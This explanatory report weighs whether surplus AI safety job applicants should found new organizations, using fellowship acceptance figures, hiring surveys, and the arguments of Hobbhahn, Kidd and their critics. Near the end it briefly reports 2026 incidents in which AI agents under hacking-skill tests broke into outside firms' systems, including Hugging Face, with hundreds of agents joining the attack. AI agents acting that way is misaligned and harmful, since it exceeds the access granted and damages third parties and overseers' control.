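# Founding new AI safety organizations when jobs in the field are scarce

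## The shortage of openings and the kinds of organization people start

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. People in the field work at the companies that build the largest models, at nonprofits and small firms, at universities, and at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2026, there are more people able to do this work than paid jobs for them, which this report calls an applicant surplus. Some of those without a job start their own organizations, such as research groups, companies that test AI models, and training programmes.

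People in the field disagree about whether those who can't find jobs should start new organizations. Some want many more organizations. Others would rather see the existing ones grow and new ones held to a high bar. A third group wants funders to work out which organizations are missing and then recruit experienced founders to build them.

### How people get in

Newcomers normally go through several stages of training before they are offered a salary. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post last updated in September 2026, arranges these stages in a grid. At the bottom are activities a person can start within a week, such as a reading group or a weekend hackathon. Next come structured introductory courses, the best known of which are run by the training organization BlueDot, and then a first research project with a mentor. The top row holds incubators for founders,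 ordinary jobs and competitive full-time fellowships, which are paid training programmes of several months in which newcomers do research under a mentor. The post notes that its placements, made with the help of an AI model, are open to argument, and one commenter disputed the placement of two programmes in the same row.

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is the largest of the research fellowships, with bases in Berkeley and London. In summer 2026 it offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals, according to its call for applications. The round drew 2,203 completed applications, excluding duplicates, and 126 people (5.7%) got offers. These counts come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis on a separate website. MATS's programme page, *Summer 2026*, lists 100 mentors and 120 fellows, which is consistent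 with 126 offers, but it doesn't give the number of applicants.

A language model first screened out about 200 applicants who clearly fell short. Automated scoring against fixed criteria then cut the pool from 1,991 people to 804. On the empirical track, by far the largest, research skill made up half of the score and technical execution another 35%. Mentors first read the applications at this stage. They invited 519 people to a test or an interview and ranked 189, of whom 63 ended up on the waiting list.

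Of the people who passed the central scoring, 678 received no offer. Lack of room may not explain every case, because a mentor may have left someone unranked after finding the application weak. The 63 people on the waiting list are stronger evidence of a shortage of places, because at least one mentor had listed each of them as someone to work with.

Other programmes are about as hard to enter, or harder. Kairos (2026), which runs the mentored research training programme SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to take well over 500 people, or a little over 8%. The rate in an earlier round was around 18%, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's diary. The same applicant spent 22 hours on a single application to MATS. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026)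 records 240 applications for 14 places. Weronika Zurek, who surveyed the field's hiring in spring 2026 for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, put the acceptance rate of many fellowships below 3%, based on her own research, then unpublished. She also expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish such programmes in 2026.

Those people then look for work, but most of the openings are for people with more experience. MATS planned in 2026 to fill more than 40 posts within a year. One of them, described in MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026), calls for at least three years of recruiting experience, and MATS discourages entry-level recruiters from applying. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 roles that eight safety organizations had open on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were early-career roles, meaning that the title marked the role as junior or the description set a minimum of two years' experience or less,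 while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and leaves out every organization without a machine-readable job feed. Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, so a few of those roles may also have been open to beginners.

Ratios of applicants to hires at single employers are harder to find. One organization received 670 applications for one special-projects position, according to interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety*. If it hired one person, it hired 0.15% of applicants. That rate makes the competition look stiffer than it is, because applying takes little effort, and recruiters in the same interviews complained of AI-written applications and of candidates who could not discuss the experience on their own résumés. But another hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates a round who looked ready to advance, and positions still stayed empty for months.

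Employers can have hundreds of applicants for a job and still leave it unfilled. John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, attributed this to a shortage of supervision. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, even where there is money for more salaries. Organizations therefore hire people who need hardly any guidance, and they rely on the word of colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Teichman found that AI tools add to the preference for experienced engineers, who catch bad machine-written code that juniors often accept. These are impressions from interviews, few of them with people from governance organizations. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a consistent point in February 2026 in *80,000 Hours says we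 need more people*, writing that a field can need more people without having the management capacity to absorb them.

AI safety is mainly short of first jobs and of people to supervise new hires. The shortage is less severe for people who complete MATS, the best-known programme, which reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field.

### When no post opens

Many people apply again. About a quarter of the applicants to MATS's summer 2026 round (567 people) had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*. Most of that advantage came from passing the early stages, and the gap was much smaller among people who reached the mentors. It may also be that only the stronger candidates reapply.

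A second option is independent research on a grant. The best-supported version is the extension that MATS offers its own fellows, which provides six to twelve more months of funding and mentorship. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied for it. People whom the fellowships have rejected must find a funder, and usually a mentor, on their own. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, wrote some years ago, when the programme still took about 15% of applicants, that many of those it rejected were very proficient and that independent research was a worse option for them than the fellowship.

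Some people take another fellowship instead. The best count comes from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. Clay chose programmes that he thought could lead straight to a job, but 72 people (11.1%) still went on to another fellowship. The share was 6.9% for MATS and about 20% each for ERA, a research fellowship, and Talos, which places people in European policy work.

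| Fellowship | Profiles | Took another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 11.1% |

Clay thought 11.1% looked inefficient. A commenter replied that some people need six months to change careers while others need three, and that a second fellowship is a reasonable way to fund the extra three months. The data can't settle the disagreement because they show that someone moved on to another programme, but not whether a job was available at the time. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher with a doctorate in alignment and two earlier technical fellowships, who might have been unable to find a job or might just have wanted to work on that project.

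Clay's dataset has other weaknesses, most of which he pointed out himself. It covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people are less likely to list less prestigious programmes. It also includes current participants, which lowers the 11.1% figure because they have not yet had the chance to take a further fellowship. Clay's other headline figure, that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, is less reliable because he had no formal definition of "working in AI safety". When a reader asked how he had defined it, he replied that he had been "eyeballing it a bit".

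The remaining option is to found an organization, which is rarer than the others. Zurek guessed that the number of new organizations in the field each year is in the low tens, but stressed that she had no solid data.

### The forms a new organization takes

The simplest kind of organization is an informal team on a grant. A funder pays one or more people, who work together without forming a legal entity. EleutherAI, a group that trains and studies open language models, came close to this in its early years. It began in 2020 as volunteers on a chat server, using donated computing instead of a cash grant, and set up a nonprofit only in 2023.

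A fiscally sponsored project operates inside an established charity, the fiscal sponsor, which receives and administers the project's money. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, started in 2023 as a project of the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities. It has since become an employer of some size and recently advertised openings across all its teams.

An independent nonprofit is its own legal entity and has no owners. One example is the Alignment Research Center, a small group in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave.

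A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is the most prominent example, but it is far larger than anything a few researchers who couldn't find jobs in the field would set up.

A venture-backed company sells shares to investors who accept a high risk of failure in return for a chance of very large gains. Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million in April 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Venture backing is a source of money rather than a legal form, so a public benefit corporation can also have it, as Anthropic does.

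What each needs at the minimum, leaving aside differences between countries:

| Form | Legal person | Bank account and payroll | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal team on a grant | None; members sign as individuals | Members' own accounts; no payroll, and each member handles their own tax | None |
| Fiscally sponsored project | The sponsor | The sponsor's | The sponsor's |
| Independent nonprofit | Its own, plus charitable status if donors want tax relief | Its own | Its own directors or trustees |
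| Public benefit corporation | Its own company, with the public purpose in the charter | Its own | Directors who must weigh that purpose against shareholders' returns |
| Venture-backed company | Its own company, with shares to sell | Its own | Directors, often with an investor among them |

A lawyer or a sponsor can handle the paperwork but can't provide a research lead. Any of these groups that plans to do research needs someone who can set a research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods that will keep a team busy for a year or more. Teichman's interviewees wanted to hire such people, so someone employers have passed over is on average less likely to be one.

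This is true only on average, because the selection is noisy. Zurek points out that even the best methods of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later performance, and that reviewers with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. Some good research leads must be among the rejected, but it is hard to tell from outside which ones they are.

### Two reasons for founding

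People start organizations because no job was available, or because nobody was doing a particular piece of work. Their grant applications and websites can look the same in both cases, and a founder who couldn't find a job has good reason to write about the neglected work and leave out the job search.

A founder who starts an organization because they cannot find a job would probably accept a good offer from an existing employer. The field loses little when such a person founds something, since they would otherwise be applying for more jobs. But their situation does not show that the new organization is needed. In one case, 670 people applied for a single position, which is evidence that many people want to work in AI safety but does not indicate which research is going undone.

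People who found an organization to fill a gap start from work they think needs doing. In the announcement that covers its SPAR figures, for example, Kairos lists several incubators (programmes that help people find co-founders, advice and first funding) and argues that they leave a substantial gap in support for non-technical projects whose founders know the field well. It therefore plans to open its own incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027. Kairos was hiring for ten roles at the time, so nobody there was short of a job. Zurek identified another gap, in training programmes for people who protect AI systems against theft and attack. She thought that starting more of these programmes would probably be valuable, but was unsure how far AI's own hacking skills would change that work.

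When the case for an organization is made before anyone has offered to run it, the difficulty is finding a founder. Anyone able to run it may well already have a useful job, and the field loses that work when they leave. People can also be wrong that a gap needs filling, since it may exist because others tried the work and gave up, or because the work isn't worth much.

In practice, a founder can have more than one of these reasons. Someone rejected by three fellowships, for example, may be the first to notice that a certain kind of training doesn't exist. The useful questions for a funder are whether the founder would otherwise be doing something valuable, and whether somebody else would do the organization's work if the founder didn't.

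## The case for starting more organizations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023), Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently co-founded Apollo Research, argued that the field needed more employers because the existing ones weren't growing fast enough to take in the people who wanted to join. He wrote that Apollo's hiring round had drawn many more people who met a reasonable standard than it could employ. Those it couldn't hire would probably have been enough to staff several new groups.

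Hobbhahn wrote that it is normally smarter to join an existing organization, learn from the people there and build a team inside it, and he thought nearly everyone who already had such a job should keep it. He still argued for founding new organizations because so many able people couldn't find jobs in the field and because he thought there was little time before AI became dangerous. He had a personal stake in the question, and he said at the start that the essay was "certainly biased".

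### How large the surplus was

Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many able people as positions. The lower figure includes only people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired. The higher figure includes people who could do so within half a year or less, given decent mentorship.

He based this estimate on an overall impression from Apollo's applications, rejections he had seen at training programmes and at employers such as Anthropic, and conversations with other people who were hiring. He offered no firm method and hoped that somebody would do the estimate properly. He did not share the underlying numbers because some were confidential.

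Impressions like these count some people more than once, because someone who applies to six employers and gets no offer adds six rejections. Hobbhahn had five or six employers on his list in 2022 and received no offer, as he wrote in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023). Counting rejections also misses people who never apply, which is an error in the other direction. Hobbhahn thought technology companies employed many such people, who had a solid background in machine learning and would switch to a safety job if a stable one existed.

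The upper figure also depends on mentorship. If there are 20 able people for each place and only 2 could contribute within a month, the other 18 need more time and usually a mentor. A new organization can employ them only if it brings its own mentors.

### Why they had nowhere to go

Employers in most industries expect a new employee to contribute little for the first few months and treat the training as an investment. Hobbhahn wrote that AI safety organizations could skip this training because enough applicants were useful from the first day. This suited each employer, but it left out people who would have been good after some training.

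Hobbhahn was less sure why employers hadn't expanded. Funding had shrunk after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had given heavily to the field, collapsed in 2022. He also suspected that some earlier grants had made funders cautious. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had given a large early grant to OpenAI, which later became one of the main developers of the technology that safety researchers worry about. He thought that, as a result, funders might have been waiting for good proposals while potential founders waited for a sign that money was available.

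A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay wrote that they used to prefer expanding existing organizations because those already have managers and an office. They changed their mind after talking to people who worked at some of them. They learned that large groups were harder to coordinate and slower to change direction, and that one team's mistake could damage the other teams' reputations.

Rejected applicants could still do research independently on a grant, but Hobbhahn thought this suited few people and only for a while. He believed that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk, and that most people work better in a team. He had the impression that women were especially reluctant, though he called this evidence anecdotal. Grants were also hard to get. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays for many small projects in the field, was short of money at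 the time.

Hobbhahn therefore proposed a standard starter grant for groups of up to five people. It would provide $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year of research, or $500,000 to $1.5 million for a full group, to cover salaries, computing, an office and other costs. Elsewhere in the essay he suggested $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months, or $100,000 to $200,000 per person over a year. If the work went badly, the group could close, and he thought the field would lose little.

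These sums are in line with what the field pays for training. Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow in 2026 at $40,800. A fellowship lasts about three months, so that is roughly $160,000 a year, near the middle of Hobbhahn's range. But MATS fellows work under an experienced mentor, which members of a new group might not have.

Funders didn't take up the idea at the time. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person handling Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research, replied to Hobbhahn that she would be excited to fund some new organizations. But she set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training or research, because grants to start organizations had often led to complications, particularly with younger founders.

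### Four objections and Hobbhahn's replies

One objection is that the field lacks good research agendas and people who can lead them, so new organizations would have neither. Hobbhahn replied that people can learn to lead research by doing it. He said he knew many people who had never led a project but could run an agenda for three to ten people. Until they had their own ideas, they could repeat other groups' experiments, extend existing work or take on projects that other organizations wanted to hand over. His list omits the slower option of studying the problem itself until a new approach emerges.

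This reply rests mostly on Hobbhahn's judgement of people he knew, but he gave two examples that we can follow up. He praised Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, and another researcher's work on using a language model's internal activity to find out what it treats as true. Both were fairly junior. Hoogland went on to lead Timaeus, and the other researcher led Cadenza Labs. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of organizations and their staff, lists about eight people at Timaeus and about three at Cadenza in September 2025. So junior researchers can start groups that last two years, although Hobbhahn had picked these two because they looked promising.

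Apollo wrote in a hiring notice that it was "not bottlenecked by ideas" and could easily give more people work on its existing agenda. This supports Hobbhahn's view that there was enough useful work for everyone, but it is at least as good an argument for giving Apollo more money to hire.

Hobbhahn agreed that the shortage of mentors was serious. But he wrote that every senior researcher was once a junior one, and that many newcomers have managed people in other fields. Others who could mentor well work at large AI companies, where they have good pay, computing power and strong colleagues, and little reason to take on beginners. He thought new organizations would give more people a place to learn to mentor.

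He gave no data for this, but MATS has since produced some. According to a comment by Kidd, the programme accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022 and only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Plenty of people are now willing to mentor, at least for MATS, but they may not be good at it. Employers may also still lack supervisors, as Teichman's interviewees said they did. Mentoring a fellow for three months is a smaller commitment than supervising an employee.

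One concern is that there are too few operations staff to handle finance, hiring, legal matters and the office. Hobbhahn had this worry before starting Apollo but dropped it because he found many good people looking for such work and plenty of outside help. His experience is direct evidence, but it comes from a single organization.

A later survey suggests he was right about some jobs and wrong about others. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reported that chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to find, and thought the skill they needed was best described as building an organization. A founder may easily hire someone to run the payroll but struggle to find someone who can take over half of the management.

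Hobbhahn gave several replies to the objection that a handful of people produce most of the valuable research and already have jobs, so employing others would achieve little. He argued that the field of 100 to 500 people was probably too small for the problem even if only a minority of researchers made a difference. Nobody can tell in advance who the best will be, so it helps to give more people a chance, and even the best get more done with a team. He added that the same objection could justify stopping at 10,000 people or at a million, so it gives no reason to stop at the current number.

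The last reply is logically sound, but it shows only that the objection doesn't identify the right size for the field. Each additional person could still contribute less than the one before. The reply about prediction is also hard to reconcile with Hobbhahn's other writing. After conducting 70 to 100 interviews, he reported that he could judge a candidate's fit surprisingly well in a short time, and that the hiring process was "fairly meritocratic overall". If so, the people employers reject are on average weaker than the ones they hire.

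The two positions are compatible if interviews predict who will do well in a particular job but can't predict who will make an important discovery. An accurate selection process can also turn away good people because there are too few places. A MATS mentor who commented on the later post thought the early stages were less accurate than Hobbhahn believed. He found CVs very noisy, and after seeing applicants' work on a ten-hour task, he accepted many who had looked mediocre on paper.

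### Kidd's argument about founders

Ryan Kidd took up the case two years later in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He argued that the field discourages the people who might create jobs, whereas Hobbhahn's argument had started from the people without jobs.

Kidd wrote that researchers and well-known writers get more status than people who build organizations, and often better pay and easier access to advisers. Talented people who might have founded something therefore become researchers or leave the field. He also thought that the sceptical, cautious temperament that makes people worry about AI is different from the one that helps them raise money and launch a company. He added that some funders had deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations.

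He wanted funders to ask explicitly for proposals for new organizations and give examples of what they hoped to see, and he wanted careers advisers to present founding as a normal career. He admitted to a conflict of interest and described the essay as "hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like".

The claim about status is the weakest part of the case. Kidd supported it with examples, such as which guests appear on a well-known podcast, but readers disputed it. One commenter thought that founding an organization already carried high status if it seemed to be doing well. Another wasn't sure that founding was still undervalued, given how much activity there was.

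Another commenter made a better argument for the same conclusion. When someone takes a job at an existing organization, their contribution is the difference between them and the next-best applicant, which may be small when hundreds of people apply. A founder's contribution includes all the jobs the new organization creates, but only if nobody else would have started something similar and the new staff do more good there than they would have done elsewhere.

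Kidd's main evidence was that applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year from mentors and 1.8 from fellows, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of only 1.25. He wanted the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years, and argued that this would require people who create jobs and training places for many others.

The first version of the essay put the growth in mentor applications at 1.5 times a year and said that fellow applications were growing even faster. In the revised version, mentor applications grow faster than fellow applications. This matters for the objection about mentors because, on the revised figures, the number of would-be fellows per would-be mentor was falling each year instead of rising.

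### How long tenfold growth takes

A number that grows by a factor of *g* every year becomes ten times as large in ln 10 / ln *g* years. The table applies this formula to Kidd's rates, the rates in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, and the growth Hobbhahn wanted.

| What is growing | Factor per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, field analysis | 1.21 | 12.1 |
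| Technical safety organizations, field analysis | 1.24 | 10.7 |
| Researchers at work, Kidd | 1.25 | 10.3 |
| Fellow applications to MATS, Kidd | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Mentor applications to MATS, Kidd | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Hobbhahn's preferred growth | 3.2 | 2 |

If the field grows 25% a year, it will be about six times as large after eight years. Kidd's lower goal, tenfold growth in that time, would require 33% a year, which isn't much faster than the current rate. His upper goal would require 78% a year, about as fast as fellowship applications are growing. If applications keep growing 80% a year and jobs 25%, applications per job will double roughly every two years.

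Hobbhahn based his figure on the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo space programme, which employed about 400,000. If AI alignment is similarly difficult, it might need around a thousand times the 100 to 500 people then working on it. Reaching that in 15 years would mean growing tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn arrived at tenfold every two years because he expected powerful AI sooner, by 2033 or earlier, and wanted most of the growth to come early so that people had time to gain experience. He called this part of the essay fairly speculative.

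Much of the argument depends on how fast the field needs to grow. Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth every four years, but that tenfold growth every two years would probably require more organizations. Someone who thinks there is more time could accept everything else he wrote and still prefer to expand existing organizations.

The field has grown much more slowly than either rate. Tenfold growth from Hobbhahn's starting point would have meant 1,000 to 5,000 people by autumn 2025. The field analysis counted about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Existing organizations may be worse at expanding than he assumed, which would strengthen his case. Or something else, such as a lack of experienced leaders, may limit old and new organizations alike, in which case founding more wouldn't help much.

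New organizations have provided much of the field's growth. Based on the staff listed in the analysis, organizations founded since the start of 2023 employed about two in five of the technical staff in 2025. Most of them are small, though. The 15 founded in 2024 had 83 people in total, more than half of them at Goodfire and Transluce, which do similar research. At that average size, adding 500 jobs would take about 90 new organizations. Zurek guessed that the field gains new organizations in the low tens each year.

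These counts are rough. The list of organizations was compiled with the help of an AI research tool and includes one organization twice, and the sizes are estimates based on the organizations' websites. Readers pointed out that the analysis omits researchers who do safety work elsewhere, especially at universities. It also doesn't independently confirm Kidd's figure of 1.25, because Kidd supplied some of the data.

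The arithmetic also depends on growth continuing at a constant rate and on applications being a fair measure of available talent. Repeat applicants and AI-written applications make that measure less reliable.

The biggest assumption is that ten times as many people means ten times as much progress, or at least much more of it. Kidd thought that a larger field would achieve more overall even if the average quality of research fell. Critics worry that growth would dilute the field, and some people who enter it may do harm. One commenter on Kidd's essay had spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping a safety institute with recruitment workshops. His clearest effect on any participant was to lead one to leave a job outside machine learning and make OpenAI's models more capable. He still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But anyone judging them by the number of people persuaded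 to work on AI would have counted that participant as a success.

### What still holds in late 2026

The surplus of applicants remains, and places at MATS have become harder to get. The programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, about 7% of those who completed every stage in summer 2025, and 5.7% in summer 2026. These rates show strong demand for training, but not how many of the applicants could do a job in the field.

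Some jobs remain unfilled because employers want people who need little guidance. This makes Hobbhahn's lower figure, for people who could contribute within a month, more doubtful today than the upper figure, though the upper figure still depends on mentors.

Hobbhahn wanted at least half of all MATS fellows to be hired immediately after the programme, and in 2023 far fewer than half were. Of earlier alumni, 75% now work in the field. That figure isn't directly comparable, since some of them may have searched for a long time or had grants in between, but MATS fellows' prospects no longer look like good evidence for his case, and the people MATS rejects are better evidence.

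The shortage of money has eased for at least some organizations. When Hobbhahn wrote, one commenter reported that the Center for AI Safety wasn't hiring because it lacked funds, and that fewer than half of that round's MATS fellows had received grants for independent research. In his appeal for the 2026 programmes, Kidd described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and planned to expand it. An established programme can raise money more easily than a new group, so this doesn't show that anyone would now fund Hobbhahn's starter grants.

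People who want to start an organization also have more help. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay wished that AI safety had an incubator, and by 2025 Kidd could list several. For autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and people who build up the field. Its first fellows began on 28 September, so it is too early to tell what they will start.

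## The case for enlarging existing organizations and keeping a high bar for new ones

Some people who want AI safety to grow would prefer to expand established organizations. They mostly accept that the field turns away able applicants, but they doubt that a new group of three or four people, with no experienced manager and nobody to handle the accounts, is the best place for those applicants. Few of them oppose all new organizations. The disagreement is about how good the founder and the plan have to be, and even the harshest critic of Kidd's essay thought that many more people should found something.

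### How small most groups are

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, lists 66 active groups doing technical work, including university groups and safety teams inside AI companies. More than half had five people or fewer, though most of the staff worked in larger groups.

| Size of group | Groups | Staff | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people or fewer | 38 | 128 | 21% |
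| 6 to 14 people | 14 | 129 | 21% |
| 15 people or more | 14 | 347 | 57% |

New groups are smaller still. The median group founded in 2024 had three people in September 2025.

Individual entries in these lists can be far off. McAleese listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, as having 10 technical staff, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. An employee of a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

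MATS has since paid a contractor for a more thorough count. In spring 2026 the contractor tried to find every organization in the field and estimate its staff and spending, mostly from public information. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later that year, and described some of the difficulties in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). Some people appear on the staff pages of several organizations. Many websites contain only a statement about how serious the problem is and a contact address, with no sign of later activity. A Chinese policy association that McAleese had listed with ten people turned out to have no staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington with 34 employees, does not appear on his list.

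Kidd put the number of organizations at about 150 in late 2025, while McAleese's two lists had fewer than 120. Their sizes matter more here than the exact total, because most objections to new organizations are to very small ones.

### Whether founders would do more as managers

One reader of Hobbhahn's essay guessed that most people who can found an organization could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and would probably achieve more there. The founder of a three-person group manages two people and has to raise money for all three. In an established organization, the same person might lead a larger team while someone else raises the money.

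Hobbhahn replied that it depends on how much managing the person would get to do. Existing organizations were hiring slowly, and he thought someone could build a team faster by starting a new one. A founder might also have a research agenda that no existing employer wants to pursue.

In most industries, large and small companies grow by similar percentages, so large ones add more people. At 25% a year, an organization of 48 hires 12 people and a team of four hires one. But twelve teams of four would also hire 12 people, so this pattern gives no reason to expect faster growth from one large organization than from many small ones, or the reverse. It does suggest that someone who wants to manage a large team soon is usually better off joining a large organization.

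METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Goodfire are exceptions. McAleese estimates that METR had 31 people about two years after it became independent, and that Goodfire had 29 within two years of its founding. Few managers elsewhere in the field could have built teams of that size so quickly. The two are not typical models for a new organization, since the median was three people.

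The argument about managers is strongest when the potential founder has a good offer from an existing employer. Most of the applicants described earlier have no such offer, and some live in countries with no AI safety organizations. For them, the alternative to founding may be a job outside the field. But if several employers have considered someone and none would trust them to manage a team, a funder should want to know why before funding them to start an organization.

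### The cost of doing everything twelve times

Every organization needs accounts, payroll, insurance and someone to raise money. Twelve separate teams have to arrange all of this twelve times.

The budget below uses illustrative figures to compare twelve hypothetical teams of four with one hypothetical organization of 48. Each employee costs $150,000 a year. Each small team spends half of one person's time on leadership and fundraising, and the same amount on operations. The large organization has two full-time leaders and four operations staff, and its twelve team leaders each spend a fifth of their time coordinating with one another.

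| Illustrative yearly budget | Twelve teams of four | One organization of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $7.20m | $7.20m |
| Accountants, lawyers, insurance | $0.48m | $0.12m |
| **Total cost** | **$7.68m** | **$7.32m** |
| Full-time posts spent on leadership and fundraising | 6 | 2 |
| Full-time posts spent on operations | 6 | 4 |
| Full-time posts spent on coordination | 0 | 2.4 |
| **Full-time posts left for research** | **36** | **39.6** |
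| **Cost per research post** | **$213,000** | **$185,000** |

On these assumptions, research costs about 15% more in separate teams, but two changes together could easily close the gap. If the small teams shared a back office that halved their operations work at no extra cost, their cost per research post would fall to $197,000. If coordination in the large organization also took twice as long as assumed, its cost per research post would rise to the same amount.

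Shared back offices already exist. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, manages research expenses for 26 groups, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. Hobbhahn also thought that operations hardly matter when a handful of people are testing an idea for six months.

The value of research can vary by much more than 15%, so even a saving of that size would be a poor reason to reject a team with an unusually good idea. But if a team plans to do much the same work as an existing group, the saving is a fair reason to suggest that they join it.

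### More places where things can go wrong

A commenter on *There should be more AI safety orgs* objected that every independent organization adds another point of failure. The risks the commenter listed included leaks of hazardous findings, research that accidentally makes AI more capable, mental health crises, conflict between organizations, and the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when any one of several groups can take a risky step alone, because the group that most underestimates the risk may take it even if all the others would hold back.

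Suppose that twelve groups know of a dangerous way to get around a model's safeguards, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, compared with 5% for a single group. Real groups read the same arguments and can consult each other, so their mistakes would overlap and the true figure would be lower, though usually still higher than for one group.

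The commenter proposed putting new teams under established organizations, both legally and in practice, and limiting their access to dangerous information. An experienced director could then stop a bad publication, but could also block useful work by all twelve teams, and that risk grows with the organization's size.

Hobbhahn agreed that some groups could do harm. He wanted them to consult trusted outsiders about risky findings and limit what they disclose, and he wanted funders to choose leaders with a record of caring about safety. He added that in 2023 an organization with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a model close to the most advanced ones. That limits the harm a poorly funded group could do by training models, but leaking a dangerous finding takes very little money.

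OpenAI, the field's most consequential case, became very large after its early grant from Open Philanthropy. When Kidd called for more founders, the critic mentioned above replied that the central examples of founders in AI safety were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. The critic expected that many young people encouraged to found something would end up selling practice tasks to AI companies for training their models, and that this would probably make things worse.

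Kidd knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that he thought promoted safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within a year or two. Kidd's comparison also gives every organization the same weight, though one company like OpenAI can matter more than a hundred small groups.

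Keeping organizations separate doesn't necessarily protect one from damage to another's reputation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco offices after an activist, said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI, allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI, a different organization, both condemned violence, but the incident still led people to question whether AI safety activism in general was wise.

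### Two cases from 2026

In 2026, AI models entered outside firms' computer systems after tests that Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, had helped set up. Kidd had listed Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, among the field's successful organizations. A misunderstanding between a developer and a separate evaluator working on the same test can become a safety problem, so the case gives some support to the worry that more organizations create more points of failure.

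OpenAI, a very large organization, had a similar failure in July 2026, when its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. We can't tell from two failures whether separate evaluators make such accidents more likely. We would also need to know how many comparable tests each kind of organization ran without an incident.

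After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, to investigate. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI probably could not have produced an equally credible account of its own agents' behaviour, so the investigations are good evidence that the field needs some organizations outside the AI companies.

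They are weaker evidence for founding many new organizations. Redwood dates from 2021 and runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, much like the arrangement that the commenter on Hobbhahn's essay recommended, but it became independent in 2023. Neither the Irregular case nor the Hugging Face investigations settle whether the field should have more organizations.

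### Inexperienced founders and weak oversight

A junior employee who makes a bad research decision usually has a supervisor who can correct it, but a founder may not. One reader of Kidd's essay thought people should generally get some experience in the field before founding anything, because founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. The same reader struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

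Ordinary start-ups get some of this feedback from the market, because a company whose product nobody wants eventually runs out of money. A safety nonprofit can keep going for as long as its funders like the work, even if the work is useless.

A good board can help, but experienced directors are scarce, and twelve organizations with five directors each have sixty board seats to fill. The contractor for MATS noticed one investor in senior positions at four organizations. Kidd explained that this person had funded many safety organizations and that frequent funders often end up in leadership or advisory roles. These funders bring experience, but they have less time for each organization and may be slow to criticize something they funded.

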